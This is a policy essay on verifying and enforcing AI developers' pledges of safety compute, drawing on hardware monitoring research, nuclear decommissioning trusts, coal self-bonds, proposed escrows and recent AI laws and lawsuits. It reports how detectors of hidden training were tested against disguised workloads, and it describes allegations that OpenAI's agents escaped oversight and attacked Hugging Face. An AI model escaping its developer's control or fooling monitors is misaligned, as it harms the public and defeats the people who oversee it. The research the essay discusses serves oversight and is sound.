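Most of this work borrows from arms control. Shavit takes the inspection of nuclear reactors as a model, and Baker and colleagues want methods that work even against governments determined to hide a violation. To show that nobody has carried out a forbidden training run, a checker has to account for nearly all the relevant compute and also search for secret data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains how a data centre might keep a register of what its chips did, let others verify it, and then show that too few chip-hours remained for a violation. The paper describes this as difficult. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after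 five years of serious effort.

A developer that wants to prove it ran its promised safety research has a much easier task, because it holds the evidence and wants the auditor to see it. If a job has no records, the auditor doesn't count it and the developer gets no credit for it. Baker and colleagues accept that a checker can skip or simplify some steps when verifying positive claims about how a company used its compute. Secret data centres matter only because they would raise the total compute used to calculate the share spent on safety.

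Harack and colleagues also find that states can already verify agreements to pool resources for a common purpose, because the institutions that manage the pools usually give members enough information to detect misuse. A safety reserve is more like one of these pools than like a ban on dangerous models, so the pessimistic conclusions about arms control do not apply to it.

Verifying that compute was used for safety raises some difficulties that looking for forbidden runs does not. Someone hiding a forbidden run wants to conceal compute use, whereas a developer short of its safety target wants to invent or inflate safety work. Rerunning a sample of jobs guards against invented jobs but not pointless ones, which can also be repeated successfully. An inspector looking for a forbidden run needs to know properties of the model, namely its size, training data and abilities, but the auditor of a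 reserve needs to know why somebody ran the job, and the model may contain no evidence of that.

### Tests on real chips

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested whether measurements from outside a job can reveal what a chip is doing, using readings that chips already produce. The researchers collected these readings from 93 training jobs, 59 of which they had disguised as something else, and from 59 jobs that involved no training. According to Kimpson's summary, their classifier recognised training with 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip. It caught only 43 percent of one kind of disguise it had not seen before.

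In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe to measure the electric current going into a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From the current alone, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They also disguised training in four ways. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but did worse on the fourth until they added a second test.

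*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for an auditor, because it compared a chip's activity with what its operator had declared. Kimpson recorded the current of an H200 while it ran a model for users or sat idle, then fitted a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor needed no examples of forbidden work. It detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among the declared work, some only five seconds long, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

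Kimpson tested the monitor on one chip and one small model, with an operator who did not adapt to it. The monitor also depends on a complete and uncontaminated reference recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly whenever that work runs, so the fault is obvious. But the monitor can miss hidden training, without any sign of failure, if the operator has contaminated the recording.

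False alarms would be a serious problem in a large data centre. At one per 8.8 chip-hours, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would produce about 820,000 false alarms in a month. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but even a rate a hundred times lower would produce more than 8,000. Measuring the power supplied to a whole building would need far fewer sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a way to detect training from such measurements, though its evidence comes from a mathematical model of power use, not a working site.

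All these methods are designed to detect training, which seldom shows whether a safety reserve was used for safety work, because safety researchers and product teams both train some models and test others. A sensor could reveal that chips set aside for safety tests were used for training instead. But none of these experiments tested whether the methods can distinguish a safety team's training run from a product team's, and the current going into the chip may well be the same for both.

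### Hardware attestation

Some recent chips support confidential computing, which seals off a program so that even the owner of the data centre cannot see its code or data. In a process called attestation, the chip can also issue a signed statement about the program it ran, and an outsider can check the signature. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes going further, with a special processor beside each AI chip that would issue receipts for the data a job processed and what the job did with that data.

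Such receipts would suit a safety reserve well. They could establish which program ran, on what hardware and when, without revealing the program to the auditor. Only the chips in the reserve would need the feature, because the developer is claiming credit only for them, whereas a government looking for forbidden training would need it on almost every chip. Like a sensor, though, a receipt cannot show why a researcher ran the program.

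The technology is not ready to be relied on heavily. Nvidia's H100 and several other processors already support confidential computing, but *Governing Through the Cloud* found in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these auditing methods in working data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every attack by a state. The most optimistic experts estimate that hardware rival states could trust would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get round both chip features and outside sensors until there is much more research. In its 2026 report, the Institute for Progress recommends prize competitions, a consortium to build prototypes, and the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that none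 exists.

These doubts mostly concern governments with expert hackers and unlimited physical access to the chips. A company might well relabel a training run to meet a safety target, but breaking into its own hardware to forge receipts would be an enormous risk. Fairly ordinary security may therefore be enough to check a company's safety pledge.

### Inspection and trade secrets

Even a log without any code can be valuable to a competitor, because it may reveal when a company started its next big training run, how many chips the run uses and how often it fails. Code and training data are more sensitive still. Harack and colleagues discuss the same problem for states, which may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance would make them less secure.

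Auditors can do much of an inspection without secrets leaving the building. They can read logs on the company's premises and take away only totals and percentages. The company can also send the auditor a hash of each day's logs and job records. The hash reveals nothing about their contents, but when the auditor later picks 60 jobs, the company has to produce records that match it, so it cannot rewrite them after learning which jobs the auditor chose.

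If the auditor needs to repeat part of a job, the company can load its code and data onto trusted computers like those Shavit describes, which have no connection to the outside world. The auditor would learn only whether the results matched. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides inspect and guard. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* raises the possibility that an AI agent could one day examine the evidence and pass on only its conclusion.

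Stricter versions of these protections let the auditor notice less. An automatic comparison of results won't reveal that an experiment makes no sense as safety research, but an experienced researcher reading the code might see it in minutes. For a safety reserve, it would be better to let a few trusted people read the sampled jobs in full, under a duty of secrecy, and to use the sealed computers only for work on the company's newest models.

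Inspection also takes money and compute. Shavit expects companies to accept a 1 percent overhead far more readily than a 20 percent one. If inspection used 1 percent of all a company's compute, it would use a fifth as much as a 5 percent safety reserve. If it used 1 percent of the reserve alone, it would take only one in 2,000 of the company's chip-hours.

### What only the staff know

Logs record only what ran, so an auditor has to ask people whether researchers decided not to propose experiments because everyone knew the answer would be no, and whether managers asked for product tests to be recorded as safety work.

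Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers and interviews as two separate ways of checking compliance. Both are relatively simple, have precedents in other fields, and need no new technology. Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of people, any of whom might report a breach. An employee can also reveal a breach without knowing that it happened. Suppose the company declares that the safety team had 500 chips throughout March, but three engineers mention in separate interviews that they spent two weeks of that month waiting for a cluster. The auditor then knows which logs to examine, even though none of the engineers made an accusation.

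Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send many relevant employees to a nearby office controlled by the auditing body, so that nobody need fear being seen with an auditor. They are less sure how well testimony works, since that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are to the company. Testimony might never reveal a relabelling that involves only one manager and one engineer.

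People also remember quantities poorly, which is one reason to be cautious about the 1 to 2 percent reported for OpenAI's Superalignment team. Testimony is better evidence that a shortfall happened, and of why it happened, than of how large it was.

When an employee says that a particular job was not safety research, the auditor should examine that job in addition to the 60 chosen at random and keep the results separate. Jobs chosen on a tip are more likely to be mislabelled, so mixing them with the random sample would make the company's records look worse than they are.

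## Safety funds held by someone else: nuclear trusts, mine bonds and AI research funds

An auditor can find out that a developer spent its safety reserve on something else, but usually only after the money is gone. If a third party holds the reserve, the developer has to ask before spending any of it. Owners of American nuclear power plants have worked under this kind of arrangement for decades. A closed reactor earns nothing and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to dismantle, so the government requires the owner to arrange funding for this in advance.

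### The nuclear decommissioning trust

Decommissioning means taking a reactor out of service and cleaning up the site so that the government can end its licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, first set general funding requirements in *General Requirements for Decommissioning Nuclear Facilities* (1988). Most of the funding rules are now in two NRC regulations. *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* covers how an owner builds up the money, and *§ 50.82 Termination of license* covers how the owner may spend it.

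The required sum starts from a formula. For a pressurised water reactor with a thermal power of P megawatts, where P is between 1,200 and 3,400, the minimum in millions of January 1986 dollars is

75 + 0.0088P.

A reactor of 2,000 megawatts therefore needs at least $92.6 million in 1986 money. Every year the owner must update the minimum by multiplying this 1986 sum by at least 0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B, where L, E and B are the current costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste as multiples of their 1986 levels. If labour had become 3 times as expensive, energy 2.5 times and burial 10 times, the factor would be 4.475 and the minimum about $414 million. An owner may use an estimate for its own site to set aside more than the formula requires, but not less.

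The owner can pay the whole sum before the reactor starts or build it up through regular deposits. Either way, the money goes into an account separate from the owner's assets and "outside the administrative control" of the owner and its affiliates. The trustee must be a government agency or an institution whose trust business a federal or state agency regulates and examines. The owner may normally assume that the fund will earn 2 percent a year above inflation, so $67 million today counts as $100 million in 20 years. An owner can rely on regular deposits alone only if it can recover the cost through regulated prices or a charge that customers can't avoid. Other owners who use deposits have to add a guarantee.

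The NRC also restricts how trustees invest the money, most strictly for owners that cannot recover their costs through regulated prices. Those owners' trustees may not buy the securities of the plant's owner or of any other company that owns or operates a power reactor, and may hold no more than 10 percent of the trust in such securities indirectly. The owner may not manage the investments or choose individual ones. A separate federal energy rule (eCFR) lets a utility set overall investment policy, but only in writing. When the NRC wrote its investment terms, several commenters said it might need to oversee trust agreements more actively (NRC 2002).

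The ban on holding the owner's securities keeps a trust from losing its value just when the owner gets into financial trouble. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds Anthropic shares, would break this rule, and so would the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in OpenAI.

Until decommissioning starts, the owner must give the NRC at least 30 working days' written notice before withdrawing money for anything other than the trust's running costs. The trustee may pay if the NRC does not object in writing within that time. The same notice period applies to any important change to the trust agreement, and the owner must supply the new text and the reasons for the change.

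Once the plant has closed and decommissioning withdrawals have begun, the owner no longer has to give notice of each one. Each withdrawal must instead be for legitimate decommissioning expenses, leave enough to put the reactor into safe storage if something unexpected happens, and not prevent the owner from making up any shortfall. The owner can use 3 percent of the formula amount (about $12 million in the example) for planning, and a further 20 percent (about $83 million) after it has closed the plant and filed its plans. To spend more, it must give the NRC a site-specific cost estimate.

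While the reactor runs, the owner reports the fund's balance at least every two years, and annually once closure is within five years. The eCFR's *§ 53.1060 Reporting and recordkeeping requirements* requires the same two-year report for reactors licensed under a newer set of rules. After closure, the owner reports each March what it has spent, what remains and what the remaining work will cost. If the remaining money and its expected growth won't cover that cost, the report must include additional financial assurance to cover the gap. OpenAI's compute pledge, by contrast, had no rule for making up a shortfall.

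### Vermont Yankee

Entergy, an American power company, closed the Vermont Yankee reactor at the end of 2014. A week into 2015, it asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for exemptions that would let it spend the plant's decommissioning trust on managing spent fuel, without giving notice. It needed an exemption because, as an NRC licensing board explained, managing spent fuel is not a decommissioning activity. The formula for the minimum sum in the trust also excludes the cost of removing the fuel. But the fuel was still on the site, and someone had to pay to keep it safe until the federal government took it away.

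The NRC's staff granted the exemptions. That November, the state of Vermont and two power companies petitioned the commissioners. According to the NRC, they complained, among other things, that the staff had not done a proper environmental review. Herchenroeder (2016), in *NRC Denies State Appeal on Vermont Yankee Trust Fund Hearing*, put the amount in dispute at $225 million for spent fuel and other expenses. Vermont considered those expenses, which included insurance and property taxes, unrelated to decommissioning. It argued that the limit on the trust fund's uses existed to ensure there was enough money for the radiological clean-up.

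Vermont won one small protection when an NRC licensing board ordered Entergy to state in its 30-day notices whether a payment included any items Vermont had objected to.

In October 2016 the commissioners denied Vermont a hearing and ruled that Entergy could use the trust for spent fuel. VTDigger reported that they wrote that their continuing oversight gave "reasonable assurance" that enough money would remain. They also ordered an environmental assessment. The NRC's *Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc.; Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station* (2017) found no significant impact, and Schneidmiller's *NRC Gives Final OK for Vermont Yankee Decommissioning Trust Exemption* (2018) reported that Entergy had its final authorisation. A later exemption, in the NRC's *NorthStar Group Services, Inc.; Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station* (2018), gave the plant's incoming owner a narrower right to use up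 to $20 million for spent fuel on a revolving basis.

Entergy had a reasonable case. It spent the money on guarding dangerous material at the same site rather than on dividends, and the ruling did not find that the trust would run short. But the company still got permission to use the money for a purpose other than the one named in the rule. The trustee could not prevent this, because the NRC could waive its own definition. Vermont could only object, even though it would have had to live with a half-cleaned site if the money had run out.

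The commissioners have been unwilling to extend this permission to all owners. When they approved a proposed rule for plants entering decommissioning, they rejected their staff's recommendation to let every owner use trust money for spent fuel storage facilities (NRC, 2021).

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Nuclear owners can sometimes guarantee their own clean-up costs if they pass a financial test. A corporate officer commits in writing to the NRC that the owner will do the work or, if the NRC orders it, pay the money into a standby trust. Coal regulators relied much more heavily on companies' own promises, with very bad results in 2015 and 2016.

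A 1977 federal law requires American coal companies to restore the land they mine and to provide a bond before they start. Many buy a surety bond, in which an insurer guarantees to pay for the work if the company fails to do it. The law also lets states accept a self-bond, in which a company with strong enough accounts promises to pay for the work itself. Insurers charge a premium for surety bonds and may demand collateral from financially weak companies, so self-bonds saved companies a lot of money.

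Then coal prices fell, and three of the largest American producers filed for bankruptcy within nine months. The table gives the approximate amounts of their self-bonds in the states named, and the part that each company agreed to treat as a priority claim, which would be paid before most others if the company collapsed.

| Company | Bankruptcy filing | Self-bonds | Priority claim |
|---|---|---|---|
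| Alpha Natural Resources | August 2015 | $411 million (Wyoming) | $61 million |
| Arch Coal | January 2016 | $486 million (Wyoming) | $75 million |
| Peabody Energy | April 2016 | $1.14 billion (Wyoming, New Mexico and Indiana) | $200 million |

Together the states got firm protection for about 16 cents of each dollar the companies had promised. They were in a weak position to demand more. In May 2015 Wyoming decided that Alpha no longer qualified for self-bonding and gave it 90 days to find another guarantee, but Alpha filed for bankruptcy before the deadline. A company that can't pass the financial test usually struggles to afford a surety bond too. Wyoming could have tried to close the mines, but that would have cut off the income that was supposed to pay for restoring them.

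The public avoided the worst outcome. The mines kept running, and the reorganised companies and the buyer of Alpha's Wyoming mines replaced the Wyoming self-bonds with outside guarantees.

Federal rules changed little despite the scare. In August 2016 the federal office that oversees surface mining urged states not to accept new self-bonds until the coal market recovered, and it began work on a stricter regulation. It withdrew the advice in 2017, after a change of administration, and did not finish the regulation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, suggested in 2018 that Congress consider abolishing self-bonding, but Congress did not do so. Wyoming tightened its own rules in 2019.

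An AI developer's promise to reserve money for safety is like a mining company's self-bond, except that the developer does not have to pass a financial test. The promise depends on the developer's own strength, so it is weakest when the developer is short of cash or losing to a rival.

The NRC's terms for surety bonds address the problem Wyoming had. A bond must renew automatically unless the issuer gives at least 90 days' warning. If the owner does not find an acceptable replacement within 30 days of that warning, the issuer must pay the full amount into a trust before the bond expires, without anyone having to prove that the owner broke its promise. If Alpha's guarantee had worked this way, the state would have had cash in a trust instead of a claim to argue in court.

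### Outside funds for AI safety

AI companies have given some money to funds run by others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set up the Alignment Project in 2025 to pay for alignment research by outsiders. OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million in 2026. OpenAI does not select the projects or administer the money, so it cannot direct its gift to research that suits its products or relabel a product team's work as alignment.

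OpenAI gave up more control over this money than over the compute it pledged in 2023, but the sum is less than 1 percent of the billion dollars or more that the *New Yorker* said the pledge might be worth. It is also less than half of what Anthropic probably spent on safety compute in one week of July 2026. OpenAI cannot recover money that researchers have already spent. The grant agreement would determine whether it could withhold an unpaid instalment, and it has no general duty to give again. A fund that hopes for a second gift may also be reluctant to upset the donor, even if the donor has no vote on the projects.

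Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. That year the Forum announced an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered the fund at first, but the Forum later took over. The companies that pay into the fund also govern the Forum, so they now have more influence over the fund than donors to the Alignment Project have over that project. The fund may well choose good projects under either manager.

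Brundage and colleagues suggest a pooled fund for a different purpose, to pay the people who independently assess the companies. They do not set its size, and whether it worked would depend on the details.

Suppose each developer paid 0.1 percent of its compute spending into a fund. At its spending rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would pay about $18 million a year. Four companies with similar bills would raise about $72 million a year, roughly what METR alone recently raised in six months. A board with no current employees of the developers would choose an assessor for each company and set the scope of the assessment. The company could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest but could not pick a replacement.

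A voluntary pool would still be vulnerable to withdrawals, especially if two large contributors threatened to leave together after a harsh report. Members could commit to three years at a time, pay each year in advance and forfeit what they had paid if they left. That would give the board time to finish an assessment before its money ran out. A compulsory levy would be stronger. The United States already requires listed companies to pay fees that support the board overseeing their auditors.

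### Where the nuclear model fails

The NRC can end a reactor's licence when the owner has finished dismantling it and a radiation survey shows that the site meets a published standard. No similar survey can show that alignment research is complete. A trustee who waited for proof that AI was safe would never release any money, and one who paid only for successful experiments would discourage researchers from testing ideas that might fail. The trustee of a safety fund therefore has to pay for work that fits an agreed description, whatever the results.

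The cost of controlling superhuman AI is also unknown. Engineers have dismantled reactors before and can list the tasks and their prices, but the NRC's formula covers only the two common types of water-cooled reactor. In July 2026 the agency proposed changing its funding rules to accommodate other designs, according to Balch's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026). If the formula doesn't work for a new kind of reactor, a formula for superhuman AI would be guesswork. A developer and its overseers can only agree on a sum or a share and revise it as they learn more.

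A reactor's owner must clean up the site even if the trust runs out of money, because the duty comes from the owner's licence and the trust only secures the payment. An AI developer that voluntarily promises to fund safety research usually has no underlying duty to do that research. Once its fund is empty, it owes nothing more unless the agreement requires it to refill the fund.

Delay harms a nuclear trust much less than a safety reserve. Plant owners have up to 60 years after closure to finish decommissioning, and the money can earn interest in the meantime. Safety research is worth much less if it comes late, unused chip time is lost, and a claim on specific chips loses value as they become obsolete. The NRC's rules mainly prevent owners from spending too early, but a safety fund also needs protection against spending too late.

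### Terms for two escrows

In an escrow, a third party holds an asset and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. The terms below use illustrative numbers for a hypothetical developer that promises outside alignment researchers $300 million over three years, plus $120 million of cloud computing in the first year.

| Term | Money | Compute credits |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | $100 million in cash before each year begins, with a surety bond for the payments still to come | $120 million of credits, paid for in advance and registered to the trustee, with $30 million for use in each quarter |
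| Form | Cash and short-term government debt, with no securities of AI or chip companies | Credits in dollars for any chip the provider offers, at its lowest price for similar customers, with capacity reserved for the trustee |
| Eligible uses | Salaries, grants, equipment and chips for alignment research, under a written definition that excludes product monitoring and training commercial models | Computing jobs for approved projects under the same definition |
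| Release test | A research panel approves a project and its budget; the trustee pays one quarter in advance, and pays for the next when the researchers account for the last | The provider opens an account when the trustee tells it to, sends the trustee an itemised bill every month and gives the panel's auditor access to job records |
| Independent trustee | A regulated bank holds the money; five researchers with no financial interest in the developer form the panel and choose their own successors | The same bank and panel; the provider takes instructions only from the bank |
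| Unused balance | The panel must commit each deposit within 18 months, or the bank passes the rest to a named research charity | The provider refunds unused credits to the money escrow at the end of each quarter |
| Changes | The bank, the panel and the named charity must all agree in writing | The same, with the provider's agreement to any change in its own duties |
| Insolvency | The developer has no right to get the money back, so its creditors have no such right to claim | If the developer fails, the trustee keeps the credits; if the provider fails, another bank pays the unused balance under a letter of credit |

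The bank would hold the money and the panel would judge how it is spent, because most banks could not tell an alignment experiment from a capability experiment, and researchers generally should not hold $100 million themselves. In nuclear trusts, similarly, the NRC judges whether an expense is legitimate and a trustee looks after the money. The developer could warn the panel that a project would expose a security weakness, but the panel would decide what to do about it.

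Vermont's experience is the reason for the clause on changes. The named charity would receive any money the panel fails to commit, so it has an interest in opposing a looser definition that would let the money go elsewhere. It should also have an express right to sue the developer over a missed deposit. An owner of a nuclear trust can proceed if the NRC does not respond within 30 working days, but here a lack of response would count as a refusal. A slow answer might occasionally delay a sensible change, but not ordinary payments to researchers.

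The surety bond covers the money escrow's most likely failure, in which the developer makes the first deposit but skips the second. At an assumed premium of 1.5 percent, a bond for the remaining $200 million would cost $3 million in the first year. A developer in financial trouble would pay a higher premium or find no insurer willing to sell it a bond, and either would be a useful warning to its overseers. The bond should follow the NRC's terms on renewal and automatic payment.

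The risk of insolvency is a reason for the developer to pay early and keep no right to get the money back. Creditors of a bankrupt company can generally claim only what the company still owns. If the agreement returned unspent money to the developer, creditors could claim that right of return. They might also persuade a court to undo a gift that the company made shortly before its collapse, when it already could not pay its debts. Creditors would find it much harder to challenge an unconditional transfer that the developer made to the trustee while it was financially healthy.

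The compute escrow needs more attention because a credit is only the provider's promise of service. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, $30 million buys 10 million chip-hours, or about 4,600 chips running for a quarter. But when chips are scarce, a customer with plenty of credits may find none to rent, so the provider must reserve capacity. The reservation should include some blocks of connected chips large enough for the biggest approved experiment. Refunding unused credits every quarter discourages the panel from hoarding them and replaces chip time that would go to waste with money that can be spent later.

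The provider also shouldn't belong to the developer or own much of it. Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI, so it would be a poor choice to hold credits that OpenAI had promised to researchers. A developer that runs its own data centres would have to buy the credits from another company, or offer its own chips and have an outside guarantor agree to pay cash if the developer withdrew them.

These credits would suit researchers who study publicly available models, and a developer could count them towards a legal minimum share if the law allowed donated compute. They would be less useful to the developer's own safety team, which needs the company's newest models and can't copy them to another firm's cloud. For that team, the developer could keep a separate account with its usual cloud provider and agree not to move chips out of it without the trustee's signature. The trustee would need to answer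 within a day or so in case of an emergency, and every approved loan should set a date for returning the chips.

Neither escrow guarantees good research. The panel might favour its friends or an unpromising school of thought, and the developer couldn't stop its money from funding work it considered useless. Developers would probably put less into a fund they couldn't redirect. The panel can limit favouritism by publishing its decisions and barring members from voting on their own institutions' projects. The loss of flexibility is harder to avoid, because if the developer could take the money back whenever it found a better use, the fund would be another self-bond.

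## What regulators and courts can enforce

An escrow protects a reserve only if the developer agrees to set one up. When the developer keeps the money and the chips, outsiders have to rely on the law. A law could require the developer to spend on safety, punish it for lying about its spending, or make it submit to an audit. By November 2026 the European Union had imposed a loosely worded duty to provide resources for some safety work, California had banned certain false statements about AI risk, and Illinois had passed a law requiring annual audits from 2028. None of these rules specifies how much money or compute a developer must devote to safety.

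### The EU's duty to provide resources

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, lists measures these companies can take to comply. The Code is voluntary, and companies that don't follow it must demonstrate compliance with the Act in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In a statement on the same site, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

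Measure 8.2 of the *Code of Practice* (2025), in Zacherl's unofficial edition, requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, information and "computational resources". They must be "appropriate" for the risks, a term the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing them. The Code sets no minimum share of resources and no method of measuring one.

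An appendix is a little more specific about the teams that test models. They must have "adequate compute budgets", enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeated runs, and outside evaluators must have adequate resources too. A regulator could check this fairly easily by asking a testing team which runs it cut short for lack of compute.

These provisions would have done little to help OpenAI's Superalignment team. They cover people who manage the risks of a company's own models, whereas OpenAI pledged its compute to research on controlling a future superintelligence. A developer could fund its testers generously, close its long-term research team and still argue that it had followed the Code.

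The Code's rules on assigning responsibility might help more. At least one senior executive must support and monitor the management of systemic risk, and in larger companies that person cannot also be responsible for research or product development. At OpenAI, the vice president of research reportedly told the safety team when its requests for chips were refused. Under the Code, a head of research could still make that decision, but someone else in senior management would be responsible for noticing its effects.

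Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Companies that sign the Code agree to keep track of their "key decisions" on systemic risk and to show them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Office could therefore ask how much compute a testing team requested and how much it received. It would have more trouble proving that the amount was too small, because it would need some idea of what was adequate and companies still have no common way to count safety compute.

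The American state laws contain no similar duty to provide resources. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute if the legislature funds it, but doesn't require developers to contribute. Neither OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general nor the White House Accord sets a minimum for safety compute.

### False statements about safety spending

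SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain acts such as a cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

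*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its own framework. Suppose a developer announced that 10 percent of its compute went to research on keeping AI under human control, but its logs showed 2 percent. The attorney general could probably sue, because the announcement described how the developer was managing a catastrophic risk. A false figure for research on chatbot bias would probably fall outside the law.

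The developer would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. This might protect a company that counted mixed experiments generously under a published rule, but it should not protect one that knowingly left a data centre out of the total.

A promise is harder to challenge in court than a figure, because breaking it later doesn't make it a lie. Anyone alleging fraud generally has to show that the company never meant to keep the promise or knew that it couldn't. Mira Murati's reported remark that OpenAI's 20 percent commitment had never been realistic is the kind of evidence a prosecutor would look for, although OpenAI made the pledge two and a half years before SB 53 took effect.

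Vague promises are even harder to enforce. American courts often dismiss claims over "puffery", meaning boasts too general for a reasonable person to rely on. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to intervene when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI gave no starting figure or date, so almost any increase would make that statement true. The 2023 pledge was more specific, with a percentage and a deadline, but its wording allowed several very different schedules.

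A company takes a bigger legal risk when it later says it is keeping its promise. In 2024, Jason Kwon assured the senators that OpenAI was still upholding its commitment, a claim about the present that records could contradict. If a developer made such a claim now about research on loss of control, California's attorney general could investigate whether it was false.

SB 53 can also make a voluntary reserve binding, because a large developer can face a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework. If the framework committed at least 10 percent of the developer's research compute to safety research every quarter, the developer would break the law by falling short in any quarter. But no developer has to include such a clause, and one that did could later remove it by publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development by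 revising its own policy in much the same way.

The maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is also small for companies of this size, and only the attorney general can seek it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the reduction from an earlier maximum of $10 million and the good-faith exception among the changes to the bill. Anthropic spent an estimated $17 million a week on safety compute in the second quarter of 2026, so $1 million would have paid for about ten hours of it.

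Consumer-protection law covers a wider range of statements and sometimes allows larger awards. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under several laws, including the state's act against deceptive and unfair trade practices. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages, court orders and disgorgement of profits made through wrongdoing. The case concerns the safety of ChatGPT. A state that sued over a compute pledge would have to explain how the pledge misled consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because of how much compute its developer gives to alignment research. The state could more plausibly argue that the pledge contributed to a general impression of caution that won the company customers.

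Investors who sued over a false figure for safety compute in a company's filings might struggle to show a loss. A company that secretly moves chips from safety research to paying customers may earn more, so its shareholders might lose nothing until the diversion becomes public and the share price falls. Securities law would then compensate people who had been profiting from the diversion. The risk of such lawsuits also gives companies some reason to leave these figures out of their filings.

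### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Its two main legal claims are that this conduct created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair and fraudulent business practices.

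Much of California's case against OpenAI is about the attack on Hugging Face, which Bonta's office calls one of at least 80 incidents. His office says OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the filing also accuses the company of misleading consumers.

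The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

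Press accounts of the complaint do not mention the 20 percent pledge, the safety team's budget or any share of compute, but Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". To prove that, his lawyers might want records of how OpenAI divided its chips, including any requests from safety teams that executives refused, and these could become evidence even though the state isn't suing over the pledge.

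If the state is right in its complaint against OpenAI, even an official with legal power to demand records can spend months without seeing the important ones. Bonta opened his investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to The Vanguard USA, which cites CyberScoop, the state accuses OpenAI in the complaint of responding with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

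No court has ruled on any of the allegations. The latest report, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), describes Attorney General Bonta explaining the case in his weekly newsletter a few days after filing it.

The case could still affect safety reserves before a verdict, because companies often settle such suits by promising to change their conduct. Bonta could ask for a quarterly report on safety compute as part of a settlement. If a judge approved the settlement as a court order, the state could ask the court to punish a breach without having to prove the original case. OpenAI would probably resist having to reserve a fixed percentage of its compute for safety, but it would have a harder time refusing to report the percentage, because Anthropic has already published its own.

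### Audits required by law

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law that requires independent audits of AI developers. It uses SB 53's definition of a large developer and requires the same kind of framework. Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

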